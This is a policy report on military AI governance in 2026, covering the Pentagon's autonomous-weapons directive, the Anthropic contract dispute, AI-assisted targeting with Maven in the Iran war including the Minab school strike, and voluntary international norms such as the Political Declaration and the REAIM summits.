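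Some weapons are hard to classify because, as the law and policy forum Just Security noted in July 2026, they can now operate fully autonomously but forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the department does not intend the weapon to act autonomously in any mode. It therefore depends on the department's intention, which outside observers cannot see. Commanders need approval to switch or modify such a weapon to work outside its exemption, but doing so might only involve changing a software setting.

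In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow for human judgment. The AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists a reporting duty in Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, so Congress's defence committees should now learn of each waiver, the weapon concerned, the reason and the expected duration.

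Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report that found no weapon known to have gone through it since 2012. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The department might have proposed no weapon that needed the review, treated borderline weapons as exempt, or conducted reviews in secret. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

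The 2023 revision partly aimed to make the procedure usable. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, but added no major new limits.

### American policy in December 2026

Leaders of the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, have since pushed to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to make the military "AI-first". It calls for rapid access to new commercial models and for contracts that permit any lawful use of them. It also treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems.

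The contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). If suppliers cannot set their own limits on military use, the department's limits matter more.

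On 5 June Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for reliable and controllable systems and for commanders to remain accountable. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or change it without the government's approval. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter that month how the department would reduce the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgment.

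The deadline fell in early September, but no public report of a new directive had appeared by early December. The 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine, though the department could have amended or replaced it without publishing the change.

Congress may put parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next annual defence act on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the existing review process into statute and specify more of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. A central database would record failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon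 to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its sponsors evidently see these rules as a way to field more such weapons safely. Putting the rules in statute would also make them harder to change, because a defence secretary could not rewrite them without Congress.

Such rules need staff to apply them. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set standards for realistic trials, and the Senate draft would give it more work.

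Meanwhile, the department is building an organisation to use these weapons on a large scale. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending Trump a proposed commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation comes.

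The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. Its commander would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, which may conflict with that mission. Under the 2023 text, an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change substantially. A command that keeps adapting its drones could send the same three officials a steady flow of cases. Officials might respond by approving broad families of weapons in advance, interpreting "substantially" narrowly, or changing the rule.

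### Human control in NATO, British, Chinese and Russian policy

NATO's AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, resembles the Pentagon's general AI principles more than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The allies promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These principles cover all military AI, including the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out. But they do not specify who must approve a weapon or at what stage, and each ally keeps its own procedures.

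A June 2022 policy statement from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be live supervision or limits set beforehand on the weapon's operation. Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but that assurance depends on the definition of "autonomous". British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word for a system that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, a much stricter definition than the American one. A House of Lords committee objected in 2018 that this definition put Britain out of step with other governments.

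China's definition is even narrower. In April 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, they described such a weapon as one that operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns to do more than its makers expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. In a 2022 paper, China treated highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. China has not published an internal approval procedure comparable to the American one, so outsiders cannot tell how its forces apply these ideas.

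Russia has said at the Geneva talks that it accepts the need for human control but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Its examples include reliable engineering, the ability to intervene, and limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time. Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes munitions. In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic counted Russia, China, Britain and the United States among the states that had consistently resisted a new treaty on these weapons, though the four use different terms.

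Suppose a commander launches a small armed drone to circle over a district for an hour and dive on any air-defence radar it recognises. The crew can call it back by radio. The American directive treats this as an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, but the drone can satisfy the human-judgment rule because a person chose the place, time and type of target. British officials could judge that the same choices show appropriate human involvement, though Britain's 2017 definition would not have classed the drone as autonomous. It falls outside China's category of unacceptable weapons because the crew can recall it. Russian officials could argue that the limits on area and time amount to control, or that the drone is a munition and so falls outside their definition.

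All of these governments could therefore promise human control and still field a weapon that attacks without anyone approving the particular target. They might disagree, however, if the enemy jammed the drone's radio link. China's 2022 test would seem to rule the drone out because nobody could suspend it, whereas the American and British texts would allow it to continue within limits set in advance. The White House order defines controllability differently, as the ability to monitor a system and its results and correct it as needed. A rival would learn little from a shared promise of "human control" unless the governments also agreed on who decides, when, and what happens if communications fail.

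### How doctrine restrains forces and informs rivals

An American office that wanted to build this drone would need the three signatures before formal development, which gives a sceptical official a chance to object before the programme gains momentum and defenders. Lawyers would check whether the weapon could distinguish a military radar from a similar civilian one well enough to satisfy the law of war. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires such reviews, so the duty to review American weapons comes from the Pentagon's own policy.

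Once the drone reached a unit, the service would have to certify that operators understood what it could do and where it was likely to fail. Commanders would have to use it in the way testers had evaluated and senior officials had approved. Rules of engagement could restrict it further. A general might permit autonomous attacks on radars during open war but require a person to approve each target during a standoff. Such an order takes effect immediately and is easier to adapt to a crisis than a treaty or procurement rule, but it depends on soldiers knowing which order is current.

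Published doctrine gives a rival some idea of what to expect. A Chinese officer who has read Directive 3000.09 knows that an American weapon is supposed to stop or seek instructions if it cannot finish its attack within set limits. After an isolated strike in an odd place, the officer might be readier to suspect a malfunction. But the officer cannot see the limits set for that weapon, or whether the deputy secretary has waived its review. Budgets, staffing and legislation may be more convincing than the text, because they take effort to change and foreign governments can follow them. In 2026 these signals have been mixed, as senators have proposed firmer rules while the testing office has faced a large cut.

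The Pentagon's safeguards also matter to allies. In questions to Hegseth published by his office, Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons so that host countries would withdraw basing and overflight rights. Because American forces depend on other countries' territory, the risk of losing access gives Washington a practical reason to maintain its safeguards even if Beijing and Moscow ignore them.

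### Whether a government can hold itself to its own rules

One objection to relying on doctrine is that the government that issued it can change it. Trump's order gave the Pentagon three months to rewrite a directive that had undergone only one major revision, more than ten years after its first version. Foreign governments had no formal part in the process. The waiver is even quicker because it needs only one official's approval. That official can grant it on grounds of urgency, which a government is most likely to feel in a crisis or at the start of a war, when an untried weapon could do most to widen the conflict.

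The reporting law should inform a few congressional committees about American waivers, and legislators can object or withhold money. The public may learn of a waiver only through a leak or a hearing, and a rival may not learn of it at all. China and Russia disclose much less about their internal rules. Doctrine is therefore weak evidence of what a state will do in wartime, particularly for an adversary that already expects that state to cheat.

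Defenders can reply that doctrine applies directly to the people who build and fire the weapons. An officer who ignores an order risks punishment, and a programme that fails its review should not proceed, but there may be no court able to make a state comply with a treaty it has broken. The United States is also among the countries investing most heavily in military AI, so rules for its forces cover many of the weapons that could cause an international crisis. It also didn't need other countries to agree before adopting those rules. The Pentagon issued its first directive in 2012, two years before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and those discussions have yet to produce a treaty.

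Critics such as the Harvard clinic argued in 2023 that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them adequately. The criticism has some merit, because a clear path to approval reassures programme managers who might otherwise avoid such weapons. But whether the directive makes the weapons more dangerous depends on what the department would have done without it. The procedure may have helped to bring about weapons that officials would otherwise have abandoned, or it may have added tests, legal review and a record of who gave permission to weapons they would have built anyway. The secrecy around individual reviews makes it difficult to judge which is closer to the truth.

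Competition puts the most pressure on a rule that only one side has adopted. In his order, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and an official who believes this may think every extra approval requirement helps those competitors. The testing rules will probably survive that pressure better than the senior review, because a commander benefits directly from a weapon that works. The review delays the programme and mainly protects other people, including civilians, allies and a rival's crews.

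## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover this kind of military AI. Officials say that a person made every final decision, so the war tested how much protection a person's approval gives when software speeds up the work leading to it.

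### From data to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting platform, drawing on public demonstrations, unpublished company documents and a book by Katrina Manson.

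Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. At Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images for objects that look like targets and put a yellow box around each one. An analyst checks the label. Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then choose one, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

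Maven also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models let staff query the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The distinction may matter little if officers mostly choose among the points the software identifies.

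### A thousand targets in a day

If a single team had worked round the clock to approve all 1,000 targets on the first day, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams dividing the list would have had about 14 minutes per target, and fifty teams 72 minutes. Outsiders do not know how many teams there were. Staff must also have prepared part of the list before the war. Ten teams working round the clock for three days beforehand would have had about 43 minutes per target.

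The pace later slowed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, his figures imply that the labour per strike fell from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar has a product to sell. Planning also includes tasks such as assigning aircraft, so the saving may not come from checks on whether a target is military. But planners can now send targets to the approving officers much more quickly, and those officers still need as long to read each file.

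### The school at Minab

At around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security writes that the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and that a second missile then hit that room. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Most of the dead were children in every count.

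The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts found fragments consistent with the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have among the countries fighting. Michigan Public (2026), citing an official who was not authorised to speak publicly, reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

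Satellite images also show that the school was separate from the military site next to it. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall divided the two by about 2016. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school had its own website. Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". A base next door may explain why American forces were attacking the area, but it would not make a school a lawful target.

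Explanations of the mistake come mostly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the fullest account, which Bloomberg published in September. American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, since the officials named reliance on AI as one cause among several.

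CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software, but they call for different remedies. If staff took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the file was sound, they showed the automation bias found in Skitka's experiments, and better software might help. If they saw warnings and overrode them, better software would achieve little unless commanders also made them check the intelligence.

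It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that it did. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people for the outdated information. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

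The Pentagon could settle some of these questions but has not published its findings. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it was still unreleased on 26 November. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. More than nine months later, the United States has not formally accepted responsibility, which is discouraging for plans that rely on governments to explain accidents quickly in a crisis.

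### Rules for weapons and software that advises

Directive 3000.09 probably did not require senior review of anything involved in the Minab strike. Maven is not a weapon, and the Tomahawk was not acting as an autonomous weapon if, as officials say, a person selected the target. The Red Cross's proposals for new law would leave the same gap because they concern weapons that choose their own targets.

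Other rules did apply. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, whether an analyst or a program suggested it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But these rules set no minimum time for verifying a target, and they don't specify what an officer should check when software recommends it.

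An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, imagines a commander facing that decision. The commander receives a target from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and a file prepared by intelligence staff the commander has never met. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. The commander approves the strike, which goes well, but worries about it for months because no published doctrine explained how to make the decision.

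If the score in this story meant that 94 percent of such targets were correct, about 60 of every 1,000 would be wrong. But it may mean much less, because a model can give a high score to an image of a building in a certain place without any information on who uses the building now. At Minab the error was in the database, so an officer who checked Maven's map against it would have found that they agreed. Approval is a real check only if the officer can see evidence from another source and has the time and authority to refuse.

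The school might have been hit even in a slower war. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), a senator complained that the site "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. Reviewers missed the mistake in those years even though they were not preparing 1,000 strikes in a day. Speed probably removed one of the last chances to catch it. Defense One goes further and argues that the strike shows Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate the steps. That is plausible for the first day, but it does not explain why earlier reviews missed the mistake.

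The Cove's article suggests procedures that would apply whatever the software is called. The operator would have to read out the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data. A second officer would have to approve the riskier strikes. The legal officer would first ask whether the evidence identifies a lawful target "independent of the AI". A rule that staff must state the date of the newest image might well have exposed the problem at Minab, since a satellite photograph from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. These procedures take time that a commander under fire may not have, but most of the targets on the first day were probably less urgent because they were buildings and could not move.

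The article also raises the question of whether lawyers should review a decision-support system again when its supplier updates or replaces the model. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven, and the directive's requirement to re-review altered weapons does not appear to cover such a change.

### The military's case

Cooper said in March that AI tools could finish in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ. Speed is valuable in the first hours of an air war because destroying launchers early prevents them from firing at attacking aircraft. American forces hit about 1,500 air-defence targets in the first 38 days.

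The armed forces also collect far more information than people can read. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software does the gathering, the same staff could in principle examine each target more carefully. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a famous targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. With so small a staff, far fewer people see each file, unless commanders assign some of the people saved to checking.

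People made deadly targeting errors long before Maven. Lawfare cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. It argues that the problem at Minab was how the Pentagon works, not the presence of AI. The changes since then give this view some support. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases by itself. In May, Cooper also wrote to his commanders that the law of armed conflict "is not a constraint on our lethality", according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM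 leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

Nobody outside the government can say whether Maven has made strikes more accurate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A fair comparison would need the number of mistaken strikes with and without the software in similar conditions. Even if the Pentagon released the Minab inquiry, it would provide only a small part of that data.

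### Limits in suppliers' contracts

The Pentagon had already accepted Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which were part of the company's terms of service, before the two sides' dispute over them. When they renegotiated their July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the limits and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic defended them. The day before the war began, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave them six months to comply, so the military could keep using Claude in Iran.

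The terms did not slow the targeting there, because they prohibited weapons that attack without a person's approval, and in Maven a person approved each target. Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to supply Claude for classified military networks through Palantir, so it evidently accepted at least some military use. Amodei's remark about Minab also shows how hard such limits are to enforce. If a supplier does not know whether its model played a part in a particular strike, it can hardly tell whether the customer is keeping to the contract.

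The Pentagon objected to the limits partly because it did not want to depend on a company's permission. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily connect other models to its classified systems. Pirate Wires, which interviewed Michael, describes an update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology. A general who plans an operation around software needs to know it will work the next day. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters have no say over a company's terms of service but can remove a president.

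The argument for Anthropic's position is that "lawful" is a low standard where the law has gaps. Existing American policy permits fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions, and the company that built a model may know better than its customer where it fails. A firm may also refuse to sell its product for some purposes, and the government can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon went beyond buying elsewhere when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required other military suppliers to remove Claude from their work for the department. In August a federal judge permanently blocked the label as illegal and without basis, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026).

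By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude. Sankar said that it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, that it lets users choose among them, and that the change had no operational impact. Anthropic's limits had some force while Claude was the only advanced model on the classified networks, because replacing it took months. Now that staff can switch between models, a company can keep its own product from being used for a particular purpose, but it can't stop the military from pursuing that purpose unless every other supplier refuses too.

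## Voluntary norms: the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Maven falls outside Directive 3000.09, but it is covered by the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which applies to every military use of AI, including software that only makes recommendations. The two-page document is a US commitment to other governments, but it is not legally binding. American diplomats announced it in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the State Department issued the current text that November.

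### What endorsing states promise

The Declaration lists ten measures, several of which concern the people responsible for a system. Senior officials should oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Governments should take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that their forces use AI lawfully. People who use a system, or approve its use, should be trained to understand its limits and guard against automation bias.

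Other measures concern engineering. Each system should have a well-defined purpose, and the military's own staff should be able to audit the data and methods behind it. Testing should be rigorous and continue throughout the system's life. If software keeps learning after it enters service, the military should check that critical safety features still work. Forces should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, and the US government regards the Declaration as an extension of that policy.

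Suppose a small country has endorsed the Political Declaration, and its defence ministry wants to buy software that finds enemy artillery. To follow the Declaration, the ministry would define that purpose in writing, so that no unit later used the software to pick out individual people without new tests. Lawyers would review the planned use, and a senior official would oversee it. The ministry would ask the supplier to document its training data. The supplier might resist, but the ministry could cite its public commitment. Operators would practise on cases where the software fails, and commanders would need a way to shut it down. The ministry could do all this without waiting for any other country, and if it had no AI policy, it could use the Declaration's ten measures as a first draft.

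A government endorses the Declaration by committing to it publicly, and the text does not call for ratification. Endorsers agree to carry out the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they do so, keep meeting, and encourage other states to join. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. A year later 58 had done so, and Horowitz's more recent count is 60. China and Russia have not joined.

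The endorsers held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a recorded event for diplomats, describes exchanges between experts and help for states with less experience. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this work stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. The United States had not resumed it by July 2026. Suspending the meetings does not cancel the American endorsement, and the Declaration has no procedure for withdrawing one.

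The suspension seems inconsistent with American policy elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons and backing voluntary guidelines instead. By then it had spent more than a year neglecting the voluntary guidelines that its own diplomats had written.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

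The Dutch government started the REAIM summits to widen a debate that had focused on autonomous weapons, and to include companies and researchers alongside governments. About sixty countries attended the first summit, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. More than fifty states, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting "Call to Action", according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. No later REAIM document has had the support of both countries.

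At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than sixty states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". Its 20 points deal with AI's effects on peace and security, responsible use by armed forces, and future governance. The United States endorsed it, but China declined, mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint gave governments little guidance on how to carry it out.

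Filling that gap was partly the job of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an independent group of experts with a two-year Dutch mandate. The commission published its report on 24 September 2025, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a notice from the UN's disarmament office about an event on the report, which has the same title. RSIS lists five core recommendations:

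- Governments should base military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- They should adopt national policies that keep humans responsible at every stage of a system's life.
- They should conclude a legally binding agreement to retain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- They should set up a permanent forum for dialogue.
- They should create a central network of experts to share knowledge and help states build up their own skills.

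Only the first two appear in the outcome document of the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. RSIS finds the omissions unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals and permanent bodies cost money. The lack of a permanent forum may be the most serious omission for managing escalation. The American and Soviet navies had agreed in advance to meet every year, whereas each REAIM summit has depended on a government volunteering to host.

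The organisers wanted the A Coruña document, "Pathways to Action", to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures" (quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Urgency*, 2026). The text opens with the benefits of military AI, including less danger for soldiers, better protection of civilians and better-informed decisions, before turning to the risks (REAIM, 2026). In preparation for the summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran a tabletop exercise on what assurances armed forces should seek when they buy AI systems. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) compares the answers from different regions, which could help ministries write contracts.

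Support for the document was much weaker than in Seoul. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 had signed by the end of the summit, according to a Beijing Daily report summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. RSIS reported 40 signatories three weeks later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45. About two-thirds of the 45 are European, four are African and three are Latin American. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

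### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

The clearest American explanation concerns a different forum, the UN. When the United States voted against a resolution on military AI there in late 2025, its delegation said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation also warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over American forces, and called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI in every domain, including the military.

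These objections do not fit REAIM well, because the summits are not UN meetings and a non-binding document cannot give anyone control over American forces. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that Washington has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role. A more likely reason is that the administration sees little use in writing international norms at all. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and the new National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as an abstraction. In June, however, a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some AI issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

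American policy may also have kept other countries away. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), drawing on a Reuters story, reported that delegates at A Coruña said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Poland and the three Baltic states co-sponsored the 2025 UN resolution on military AI but are not on the Spanish list. They rely heavily on American protection against Russia, so they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington, though there could be more mundane reasons.

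China's position is harder to explain. Its delegate told the summit that China would uphold openness and inclusiveness and deepen practical cooperation with other countries, according to Geopolitechs. The commitment on nuclear weapons that kept China from endorsing the Seoul document cannot explain its refusal in 2026, because the new text contains no such commitment, according to RSIS. One guess is that Beijing was unwilling to accept even a voluntary limit that its main rival had declined. Another is that it prefers the UN, where it has since supported a new process on military AI.

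In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn describe the two powers as increasingly detached from REAIM "at least for the moment". The summits will continue without them for now. Kenya will host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The General Assembly's discussions

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, also took the subject to the UN General Assembly. The United States supported their first resolution, in 2024, which asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. His report appeared in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that governments welcomed faster and more accurate analysis but worried about less time for targeting decisions and unintended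 escalation. Guterres urged states to consider regional confidence-building measures and to set up a dedicated process open to all.

A second resolution called a three-day meeting in Geneva, a small step towards such a process. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it in December by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China voted in favour.

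The United States did not attend the meeting, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed Maven's role in the Iran war, among other uses of military AI. Many governments and campaigners worried about speed and unintended escalation. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information, including a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants broadly agreed that more talks would be useful but reached no consensus on what else to do.

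Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a negotiating forum that any member state can join. The disagreement was largely about procedure. Russia would talk only if every decision required consensus and all the major powers took part. It called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. It proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus but had been unable to meet formally that year because of American objections. China supported a new process and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies.

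The voting rule determines what a working group could achieve. If a simple majority can decide, the group could adopt a text over American and Russian objections, but those two governments would have little reason to take part or comply. Just Security suggests they might join under a consensus rule, because they could block whatever they disliked, but many diplomats blame that rule for years of stalemate in disarmament talks. The sponsors also had to consider timing, because many states wanted to know the outcome of the separate treaty talks on autonomous weapons, due for a decision in November, before committing to another forum.

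In June UNIDIR opened a centre in Geneva for work on AI, peace and security, with money from all five of the major nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States therefore helped pay for the centre in the same year that it boycotted the governments' meeting. In October UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for the companies that build it. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The guidelines could be more useful, because a company's design choices largely determine whether operators can understand a system and shut it off.

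### The case for voluntary norms

Supporters can point first to how quickly the Declaration gained support, with 47 endorsements within nine months of its announcement. Governments sign a voluntary text more readily because they do not need to settle every definition or agree on inspections. The Declaration, for example, simply describes autonomy as a spectrum, while negotiators at the treaty talks in Geneva have spent years debating what counts as an autonomous weapon.

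The Declaration and the REAIM documents also cover decision-support systems, which most proposals for new law leave out. They avoid the verification problem that Kahl described, because each state examines its own software and reveals only what it chooses.

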